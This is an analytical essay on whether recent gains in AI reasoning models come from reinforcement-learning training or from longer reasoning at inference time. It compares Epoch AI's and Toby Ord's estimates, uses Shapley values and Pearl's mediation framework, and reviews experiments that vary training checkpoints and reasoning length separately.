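In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning, meaning how many times more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. For OpenAI's models, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and test scores of the GPT series. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match the reasoning model o1, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, which they took to be o1's base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about ninefold. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

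For Claude, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. Ho and Berg could also separate training from length for Claude, because Sonnet 3.7 can run with or without "extended thinking", a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. They measured the contribution of training as the gain from the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, informally called Sonnet 3.6, to Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking. They then divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it to get the contribution of length. The two contributions were roughly equal.

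Dividing one gain by another splits the credit on the log scale. If the total gain is tenfold, an even split means that training and extended thinking each multiply effective compute by about 3.2. On the additive scale, training raises effective compute from 1 to 3.2 and extended thinking then raises it to 10, so training would get only 24% of the credit for the increase.

Ho and Berg describe parts of their method as "quite suspicious". Their main concern about the split is that Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6 even with extended thinking off. Extended thinking multiplies that number by another 10 to 20. The contribution they credit to training therefore includes some of the effect of extra length. They also had few data points, and some test questions may have been in the models' training text.

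### Mostly length, measured in points

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), tried to exclude the gains due to that extra length from the share credited to training. Reasoning models write more than their base models even with thinking turned off. Ord therefore thought it misleading to treat their better performance in that mode as evidence that RL training makes a model smarter, as people often do.

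Ord used Epoch AI's data to plot each model's score against the average number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a log scale. The results for Sonnet 3.7 lay close to a straight line, and Sonnet 3.6 lay slightly below it. Ord extended the line to the number of tokens that Sonnet 3.6 used. The vertical gap between Sonnet 3.6 and the line is the gain from RL training at a fixed length. The rise along the line from there to Sonnet 3.7's best result is the gain from longer reasoning. The table gives both gains in percentage points.

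| Test | RL training at the base model's length | Longer reasoning | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The first test consists of high-school mathematics competition problems, and the last is modeled on a harder competition. The longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

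Ord warns that the straight line probably exaggerates length's share on the mock AIME. A score can't fall below 0%, so the true curve must flatten near the bottom, and a flatter curve would give the trained model a higher score at the base model's length. When he tried S-shaped curves, training's contribution was still much smaller than length's.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Ho and Berg start from the same base model as Ord but use a different intermediate step. They use Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off, at whatever length it then writes, while Ord uses Sonnet 3.7 at the output length of Sonnet 3.6. Ho and Berg measure progress in the log of effective compute, and Ord measures it in percentage points.

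On MATH level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points for a 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so writing two to three times as much adds roughly 6 to 9 points. If Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking off lies on the line, it scores roughly 12 to 15 points above the base model. Ho and Berg would credit all of those points to training, which would then account for roughly 34% to 44% of the 34-point improvement.

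Switching from compute to points thus lowers training's share from about 50% to between 34% and 44%, and removing the extra tokens lowers it further to Ord's 18%, so the extra tokens account for at least half of the disagreement. This breakdown is approximate because Ho and Berg's even split is a summary across tests, not a figure for MATH.

The choice of scale can matter more when scores are near zero. Suppose the base model gets 10% on the mock AIME. By Ord's figures, training then raises its score to 14%, and longer reasoning raises it to 59%. Training accounts for 8% of the improvement in percentage points but 15% of the improvement in log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0% and 100%. Longer reasoning gets most of the credit on either scale.

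Both analyses also assume that Sonnet 3.7 is Sonnet 3.6 with RL training added. Ho and Berg infer this because Anthropic describes Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Sonnet 3.5. Ord points out that if Sonnet 3.7 had other improvements too, his figure for training would include them, so RL's true contribution would be even smaller. But Sonnet 3.6 was a finished product, and if Anthropic had already used some RL training on it, the 6 points leave out the gains from that training.

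### The combination neither analysis tested

Ord's calculation is a sequential split with RL training first. The four-cell table below gives MATH level 5 scores in points above the base model at its normal length.

| | Base model's length | About 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | x |
| After RL training | 6 | 34 |

Two of these cells are test results. The 6 is an extrapolation, because Sonnet 3.7 writes at least twice as much as Sonnet 3.6 even with extended thinking off. The cell marked x is what the gain would be if the base model wrote about 30 times as much without any RL training. Neither analysis estimates it.

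Ord didn't need x, because he introduced training before length. If length comes first, it gets x points and training gets 34 − x. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so length gets (28 + x)/2, or 14 + x/2, and training gets 20 − x/2. The table below uses illustrative values of x, not estimates.

| x | Length first: length, RL | Shapley value: length, RL | Length's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
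| 0 | 0, 34 | 14, 20 | 41% |
| 6 | 6, 28 | 17, 17 | 50% |
| 14 | 14, 20 | 21, 13 | 62% |
| 28 | 28, 6 | 28, 6 | 82% |

If x is 28, the extra length helps the base model as much as it helps the trained one. There is then no interaction when measured in points, and every method gives length Ord's 82%. If x is 0, the extra length doesn't help the base model, and length's share falls to 41%. It would be lower still if x were negative, which could happen if longer answers made the base model less accurate.

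If the base model gained nothing from longer reasoning (x = 0), length's Shapley share would be half the share Ord gives it, or 31% on GPQA Diamond and 46% on the mock AIME. RL training's Shapley share would then be more than half on all three tests, including the one where Ord gives it 8%.

Ranking the two causes takes less information than dividing the credit between them. As with irrigation and fertiliser, the ranking depends only on which cause does more by itself, so it is enough to know whether the base model with long reasoning beats the trained model with short reasoning. On MATH level 5, length did more if x is greater than 6 points, and training did more if x is less. The dividing line is 9 points on GPQA Diamond and 4 on the mock AIME.

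A researcher could make a base model use 30 times as many tokens by, for example, telling it to keep working, or running it 30 times and taking the most common answer. These methods may well give different values of x, so the researcher has to specify which one counts as longer reasoning. Experiments on other models have varied training and length separately, but they can't supply the missing number for these two versions of Claude.

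### When one cause produces the other

RL training causes longer reasoning, whereas smoking doesn't cause asbestos exposure. Reasoning length is therefore a mediator, an intermediate step through which training affects the score. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) defines the parts of such an effect using the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works.

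The drug's direct effect is what it does for patients who take as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. To find the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug and giving each patient the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. He calls these the natural direct and indirect effects because each patient's aspirin use is what it would naturally be either with or without the drug.

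In the Claude example, RL training corresponds to the drug and reasoning length to the aspirin. Ord's 6 points are the direct effect, the difference between the two models at the base model's reasoning length. Pearl's indirect effect is x, the effect of lengthening the reasoning without the training. Ord's 28 points are the effect of length in the trained model. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect plus this second version of the indirect effect, here 6 + 28 = 34.

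The direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect don't always add up to the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, about a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so both effects are zero even though the drug works.

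The missing part is what Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, call mediated interaction. It arises when the treatment produces the mediator and the mediator then works better in combination with the treatment. Their formula is

mediated interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀).

In each Y, the first number shows whether the treatment is present and the second whether the mediator is. M₁ and M₀ show whether the mediator occurs with and without the treatment. RL training produces the long reasoning and the base model doesn't, so M₁ is 1 and M₀ is 0. The mediated interaction is then 34 − 6 − x + 0, or 28 − x, and the full improvement is

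34 = 6 (direct) + x (indirect) + (28 − x) (mediated interaction).

Ikram and VanderWeele give two medical examples that help interpret x. Acid reflux is an example of mediated interaction. It inflames the gullet, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only while the reflux continues, because the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. High doses of radiation are an example of pure mediation, with no interaction. They can permanently damage the gonads, and the damage causes infertility even without further exposure. If x is 0, long reasoning is like the inflammation, because it helps only in a model that has had the training. If x is 28, long reasoning is like the permanent damage, because the length would help just as much without the training that produced it.

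Ord's split credits the whole mediated interaction to length. Introducing length first would credit it all to training, and the Shapley value divides it equally between the two. Arguably, training should get all 34 points because it produced the extra length, just as Hulten credited technology with the capital it induced. The effect of training is the full 34 points for a developer who lets reasoning grow freely during training, but a developer who limits length needs the separate parts.

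Measuring a direct effect is easier in language models than in patients. Pearl explains that an experiment can't generally measure the average direct effect, because researchers would have to observe the same patients both with and without treatment. But a researcher can give the same question to the base and trained models. Ord's 6 points only approximate the direct effect, because he used average token counts for the whole test. A stricter version would hold the trained model to the base model's length on each question, since models spend more tokens on some questions than others.

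### What the customer pays for

Ord's split is the right one for a customer who already has the trained model, because it shows how much of the improvement requires paying for more tokens. On MATH level 5, 6 of the 34 points require no extra tokens, and the other 28 require about 30 times as many tokens per question. This split doesn't depend on x, because the customer can't choose the base model with long reasoning.

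A company pays for RL training once, but Ord's concern is that it pays for longer reasoning with every question. In an invented example, a company spends $100 million on the base model, $1 million on RL training and $200 million a year on answering questions. If every answer becomes 30 times as long at the same price per token, the annual bill rises to $6 billion. Attracting more customers doesn't spread this cost, because each new question adds to it.

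The straight line on the log scale also means that later gains take more tokens than earlier ones. Each doubling of tokens adds about 6 points on MATH level 5, but doubling from 1 unit requires 1 extra unit, while doubling from 15 requires 15. A customer could reasonably pay for the first few doublings and stop there.

If a company deciding whether to do RL training is willing to pay for long reasoning either way, the training adds 34 − x points. This could range from 6 points, if the base model can use the extra length just as well, to all 34, if the model can't use it at all. The 18% share that Ord's split gives training is therefore a poor guide to whether the training was worthwhile.

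### Ten thousand times more training

Later in October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that a model needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, the compute it uses to answer questions. The earlier split concerned the step from a base model to a reasoning model, whereas this claim is about the marginal effect of adding either kind of compute to an existing reasoning model.

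The main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1 in 2024. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a log scale. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

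The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to rounding. A 33-point gain from 100 times more RL compute implies that a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more. A later OpenAI graph, which also covers o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times more for the same 60-point gain. Small differences in slope produce large differences in the multiple, so "several thousand" would be a safer summary.

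Ord also compares models at equal scores. By his account, o3 had about 10 times as much RL training as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's performance. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. Ord says this fits the pattern if GPT-5 had another 10 times as much RL training, but OpenAI hadn't published that figure. Any other improvements OpenAI made between o3 and GPT-5 would also be counted as effects of RL in this comparison.

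The graphs of accuracy during training are also ambiguous. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, then the RL slope already includes some of the benefit of length. The direct effect of more RL training would be smaller than the graph suggests, and the total effect would include the extra compute needed for each answer. Ord's comparison of o1 and o3 avoids this problem because it counts the tokens each model needed to reach the same score.

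Although RL training uses compute inefficiently, scaling it up was initially worthwhile because companies had used so little of it. Ord gives the example of a company that raises its RL compute tenfold, taking total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. With about 9% more training compute, it gets a gain that would otherwise require tripling the length of every answer. But once RL and pretraining use equal amounts of compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point.

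Ord concluded that RL training would soon stop yielding gains for little added compute. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5, from another tenfold increase in RL training. A month later, his paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, based on the essay, allowed for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times.

His most dramatic estimate is that matching the jump from one early GPT model to the next would take a million times more RL compute. This combines two uncertain conversions. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute matches the 100-fold increase in pretraining between those models, and Ord then doubled the number of tenfold increases from three to six to convert inference compute to RL compute. The unrounded slopes from the o1 graphs would give a factor of about 290,000. That would still be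 far too expensive, so the rounding doesn't change his conclusion, though a better training method might.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (16 February 2026), accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more inference compute, using that compute often seems more efficient than doing more RL training. It also agrees that RL training opens up new tasks largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs.

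But it adds that the earlier model could not do some of those tasks with any amount of inference compute. For such a task, x is zero however long the base model writes, and the two kinds of compute have no exchange rate, because no amount of extra inference would match the training. Ord's rate applies only to the range of scores that a model can reach through either training or extra inference.

One of Epoch AI's two objections to the 10,000-fold figure is that it comes from slopes on a few data points, on graphs whose compute axes had no numbers. Ord's November paper had already partly answered this by including a later version of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked, which confirms that both axes span a factor of 100. There are still few data points, and outsiders don't know the details of how OpenAI trained the models.

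The stronger objection is that training methods improve. In one study of RL scaling, a newer method achieved more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If OpenAI's RL slope doubled while the inference slope stayed the same, 100 times more RL compute would match 100 times more inference. The study shows that the exchange rate depends on the training method, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish that the largest models have improved this way. Epoch AI also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make RL training efficient when it was such a small part of the total cost.

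On the same day, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord estimated that companies could increase RL compute roughly tenfold before it equalled pretraining compute, and then about tenfold again. He allowed for the possibility of research and engineering improvements, and said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. The forecast, which is still untested, concerns how much companies can gain by adding compute and doesn't claim that AI progress will stop.

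Epoch AI's other main argument is that the cost of long reasoning falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in a year and a half to two years.

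Epoch AI notes that this trend may overstate the abilities of smaller models, which developers often train to imitate larger ones and which tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Even if the trend is accurate, it doesn't refute Ord's split, because he compared short and long reasoning in the same model at the same time, and cheaper tokens reduce the cost of both in the same proportion. Customers content with last year's best performance can wait for the price to fall, but those who always want the best available model will keep paying for long reasoning, perhaps at a lower price per token.

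Some of the savings come from models that need fewer tokens, and those savings would change the split between training and length. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially more concise between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and developers can train a small model to imitate the best reasoning of a larger one. If a later model could match Sonnet 3.7's best MATH result in answers as short as Sonnet 3.6's, Ord's method would credit all 34 points to training.

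## Experiments that vary training and reasoning length separately

Ord's split left one cell of Claude's table untested, the base model with long reasoning. A developer who saves copies of a model (checkpoints) before, during and after RL training can fill all four cells by giving each checkpoint the same questions at several reasoning lengths, using the same method to control length each time.

The results form a grid, with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each reasoning length. Any two rows and two columns make a four-cell table. Plotting each row gives a curve of accuracy against length, the counterpart of a norm of reaction. Parallel curves would mean that training and length don't interact when accuracy is measured in percentage points.

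Filling the grid takes many attempts at each question. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz et al., 2025) gives the variance of a test score as roughly p(1 − p)/(Qk), where p is the score as a fraction, Q is the number of questions and k is the number of attempts at each. On a set of 30 AIME problems with 16 attempts at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. An interaction combines four scores, which doubles the standard error to about 4.6 points. With 128 attempts at each problem, the interaction's standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

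In an ordinary training run, training and reasoning length increase together, so their effects can't be separated. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model on competitive programming and tested its checkpoints on 456 other problems. Accuracy rose linearly with the log of the average number of tokens. But each point on the line is a checkpoint with more training than the last, so the same line could appear whether the extra tokens caused all of the improvement or were only a by-product of better training.

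Two of their runs come closer to separating the effect of training from that of reasoning length. In one, the model was trained with RL to judge whether programs were correct before it was trained with RL to write them. The other run skipped the first stage. Both runs reached an average of about 70,000 tokens. At that length, the model with the extra stage solved about 38% of the problems and the other about 33%, so the difference in training accounted for about 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the supervised examples of judging programs that the extra stage also required.

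### Four checkpoints of Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to the full grid. Beam is an open-weight model trained with RL for four weeks on coding, mathematics, science and other tasks. Each attempt had an effort setting that limited its tokens. An attempt that ran out of tokens earned nothing for correctness, and the shorter of two equally correct attempts earned more. The model could therefore learn to adjust the length of its attempts to the setting.

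Reflection AI tested four checkpoints on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, at a range of effort settings. The first came from just before RL training, after a short phase of supervised training on worked solutions. The others came from 39% and 79% of the way through the RL run and from its end. RL training raised accuracy at similar output lengths, so some of its effect did not depend on writing more. Reflection AI could observe that effect, whereas Ord had to estimate it for Claude by extrapolating.

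RL training also extended the range of settings over which more effort improved the score. This is an interaction because an increase in effort that no longer helped an earlier checkpoint still helped a later one.

Reflection AI states two scores in its text, both at an effort setting of 512. The model solved 35% of the tasks when 79% of the training run was complete and 41% at the end. The 6-point difference is the effect of the last 21% of the training at that setting. To calculate the interaction, we would also need both checkpoints' scores at a lower setting. The interaction would be 6 points if the checkpoints tied there, and zero if the final checkpoint already led by 6 points.

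More RL training of the same kind might not have added those 6 points. At 83% of the run, Reflection AI introduced a harder set of software-engineering tasks, the type of work DeepSWE tests. But the new tasks can't explain every gain at a fixed setting. On BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, the score at 512 rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the run, before the model had trained on any search or browsing tasks.

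The two checkpoints may also have written different amounts at the same setting. During training, response lengths shifted mainly when Reflection AI changed the mix of tasks towards longer ones. Comparing the models at equal output lengths avoids this problem, but the comparison is then no longer at a level of effort that someone chose.

### The length a model may use in training

A developer also decides how long a model may reason during RL training, and that limit affects what the model learns. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small model to solve polynomial equations, each with a different limit between 128 and 4,096 tokens per answer. They then tested every version with the same limit of 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on new polynomial equations stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens, but accuracy on arithmetic problems,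 which were not part of the training, kept improving as the training limit rose to 4,096.

The low token limits seem to have taught the model a different method. With 128 or 256 tokens, it received almost no reward at first. Its reward began to rise when its answers suddenly became shorter, and it eventually learned to answer with little working. With 4,096 tokens, its answers grew longer throughout training. The brief method worked well enough on the equations the model was trained on but transferred poorly to arithmetic.

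Xue and colleagues conclude that the training limit causes the difference, since all the models had the same 4,096-token limit in testing. But a model that has learned to answer briefly will probably leave most of those tokens unused. Some of the advantage on arithmetic may therefore come from writing more during the test, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of better training.

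Aghajohari and colleagues varied the token limit in both training and testing. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger model R1. They trained one copy with ordinary RL at a limit of 8,000 tokens and another at 24,000, then tested both at many lengths. Each copy's accuracy levelled off at around its own training limit, so raising the test limit from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens helped the second copy much more than the first. The value of extra length in testing therefore depended on the length allowed in training.

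### More tokens without more training

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all four cells for a small model. Its method, Reasoning Cache (RC), makes a model reason for longer than it would unprompted. The model works on a problem, summarises its work in a paragraph or two, discards everything else and starts again from the summary. These tests used 12 or 16 rounds, with a total budget of 192,000 or 256,000 tokens. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the trained version had standard RL training on mathematics problems. The first three tests are in mathematics and the last is in science. The table gives scores in percent and the interaction in percentage points.

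| | Neither | RL only | RC only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 54.8 | 59.4 | 66.0 | −2.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.8 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 60.2 | −5.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 40.9 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 53.4 | +5.9 |
| FrontierScience | 23.3 | 21.5 | 29.5 | 33.5 | +5.8 |

RC alone beats RL training alone on all four tests, but its share of the total gain depends heavily on the test and on which of the two is added first. On HMMT, RC's share is 83% if it is added first and 58% if it is added second. On IMO-AnswerBench, the shares are 43% and 90% respectively. The order that favours RC differs because the interaction between RC and RL training has opposite signs on the two tests.

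On FrontierScience, RL training lowered the score by 1.8 points without RC and raised it by 4.0 with RC. If the reversal is real, it is a non-removable interaction like the one in hormone replacement therapy. But the 1.8-point drop may be noise. The negative interaction on AIME may also be noise, since it is smaller than one standard error if each score comes from 16 attempts per question.

Unequal token limits also weaken the comparison. Without RC, the starting model was limited to 16,000 tokens and the trained model to 32,000. A higher limit would hardly have helped the starting model, which almost always finishes within 16,000 tokens. But the trained model may have used the extra tokens, in which case the "RL only" column includes some benefit from length. Ho and Berg's estimate for Claude has the same problem.

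Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to reason from summaries. With RC, it scored 66.3% on HMMT, compared with 60.2% for the model with standard RL training. Its lead over the starting model widened as the token budget grew. Using RL to train a model for a particular method of longer reasoning therefore increases the benefit of the extra length, at least when the model uses that method.

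Aghajohari and colleagues lengthened reasoning by stopping the model after each chunk of about 8,000 tokens, deleting everything except the question and the most recent few thousand tokens, and letting the model continue. When they did this with the copy that had ordinary RL training with a 24,000-token limit, its AIME 2025 score rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as the whole RL run had added. Chunks of 16,000 tokens helped less. They suspect that short chunks work because the model always appears to have room left and so keeps going.

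### "Longer" is not one treatment

Chunking and summarising both helped, but budget forcing, another popular method, often does harm. When the model finishes, a program removes the ending, adds the word "Wait" and makes the model continue. Aghajohari and colleagues compared this with ordinary reasoning and with chunking on three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. These are the AIME 2024 scores in percent.

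| Parameters | Ordinary | Budget forcing | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 24.6 | 37.2 |
| 7 billion | 54.4 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| 14 billion | 68.9 | 70.2 | 71.8 |

For the smallest model, repeated forcing raised the average length from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily fell. In one case, the model correctly answered 113 to a geometry problem and confirmed it when forced to continue. After more forcing, it went back over steps it had settled and changed its answer to 15. The measured effect of making this model reason for longer is −4.7 points by one method and +7.9 by another.

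The choice of method can also change which cause contributed more. Wu and colleagues tried two alternatives to RC on the starting model, with the same number of rounds and token budget. In one, they prompted the model to check and correct its previous attempt, and in the other, to refine that attempt. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| | RL training | Checking | Refining | RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
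| AIME 2025 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| HMMT 2025 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 16.9 |

On AIME, RL training did more than lengthening the reasoning through checking or refining, but less than lengthening it through RC. On HMMT, RL training did more than checking, but not more than refining or RC. The calculation for Claude treated the untested cell as a single unknown number, x. These results suggest that x depends on how the base model is made to write more.

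Sampling many separate answers is another way to use more tokens. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the starting model had failed in 256 separate attempts. With RC and a budget of 256,000 tokens, the same model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 tries. Someone who had only tried repeated sampling might have concluded that no amount of extra reasoning would help with these problems. Training still helped, since the version trained to use RC solved nearly 35%.

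Taking the most common of many answers works for mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for computer programs, because two correct programs can look quite different. They instead had the model judge its own programs and revise the ones it rejected. But the model had learned to judge programs through RL training, so this method of adding tokens includes some of the training effect it is supposed to exclude.

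Results can depend as much on the measure of success as on the method. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models trained by RL with different length penalties. With a penalty, one model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without one, it scored 19.5% with answers of over 12,000 tokens. In the paper's experiments generally, the most common answer over many attempts continued to improve as answers got longer, but individual attempts varied more, so a single attempt was often less likely to be correct.

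Shortening a trained model's reasoning is equally ambiguous. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located the point where each of eight reasoning models first reached a possible answer. The text after that point used between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Cutting an attempt off just after its first answer therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, but cutting every attempt off at a fixed number of tokens could lower it much more, because some would have no answer yet. Ord's 6 points for RL training on MATH level 5 could likewise change with how a researcher held the trained model to the base model's length.

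Developers can also vary reasoning length with an effort setting, which is a number they choose. But Beam learned how to respond to that number during RL training, so changing it may do something quite different in a checkpoint from before the training. The settings aren't comparable between developers either. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change over time, reports that similarly named settings often produce very different numbers of tokens in different model families.

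### Ill-defined interventions

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty in asking how body weight affects the risk of death. People can lose weight by eating less, exercising, having surgery or falling ill, and the effect on their risk depends on which of these caused the loss. Miguel Hernán and other epidemiologists hold that a causal question needs a well-defined intervention. On this view, "the effect of losing ten kilograms" has no single value until someone specifies how people would lose the weight.

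VanderWeele and colleagues argued that an intervention must be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. In their *Authors' Reply* to VanderWeele and other critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined. They say the idea of an intervention remains entirely unclear in this approach, and that this causes much of the confusion.

Their objection is weaker for language models, because a researcher can write the intervention as a program. "Remove the ending, add 'Wait' and continue, up to 20 times" is much more precise than "eat less". Another researcher can run the same program on the same model and should get nearly the same score. Feasibility is a bigger problem. If Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost always stops within 16,000 tokens, raising its limit to 192,000 will change almost nothing. A program could prevent it from stopping, but Wu and colleagues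 note that models forced far beyond the lengths they trained on often become repetitive and verbose.

The untested cell can therefore describe something the base model would never do by itself, like the rich southerners in the town where income determines postcode. Its value then depends mostly on the program that produced the extra text. The value is still meaningful, since people do run models inside such programs, but it may be of little use in explaining how longer reasoning helped the trained model.

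Pearl's indirect effect has a related problem, because it requires giving the base model the reasoning length it would have had after RL training. A researcher can match the number of tokens, but the trained model's tokens also differ in content, such as by including more checking. The researcher could instead paste the trained model's reasoning into the base model's prompt and ask only for the final answer. Kang and colleagues found that when a model stops at a possible answer in its own reasoning, it gives that answer more than 99% of the time. If a base model does much the same with the trained model's reasoning, it will score almost as well as the trained model. Length would then get nearly all the credit for reasoning that only the trained model could produce.

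Kang and colleagues also showed that long reasoning can help in training while adding little at test time. They trained two models by imitation, without RL, on worked solutions that either stopped at the first candidate answer or continued until the sixth. Both sets of solutions had the same total number of tokens. The longer solutions raised accuracy by 4.05 points on average, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from what the models wrote afterwards. Training on the longer solutions also made the models write more, so a researcher who saw only their output lengths and scores could easily have credited the improvement to the extra checking.

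"RL training" covers many procedures too. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with two RL methods, using low-precision arithmetic to generate the model's attempts. After 30 rounds, the model trained with GRPO scored below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while the model trained with the other method stayed above it. So the effect of RL training at a fixed length could be positive or negative, depending on the procedure.

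### Naming the procedure

The effect of longer reasoning is well defined once a researcher specifies the checkpoints, the lengthening method, the token budget and the test. On HMMT, RC with 12 rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by 16.9 points before standard RL training and by 11.9 points after it. Both figures have sampling error, but a company deciding whether to use RC needs only the figure for the model it has. The results for checking and refining don't contradict these figures, because they measure the effects of different methods.

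A researcher who wants a less arbitrary figure could define the untested cell as the best score that any method achieves with the base model and a given number of tokens. This definition suits the question of whether RL training gives a model abilities that no amount of extra reasoning could provide. Every experiment then sets a minimum for the cell. On AIME 2025, checking alone would have set the minimum gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct at 2.9 points, and RC raised it to 13.4. A better method would raise the minimum again and reduce what RL training adds to a model that already reasons for that long. An upper limit is much harder to establish, because it would have to cover methods nobody has tried.
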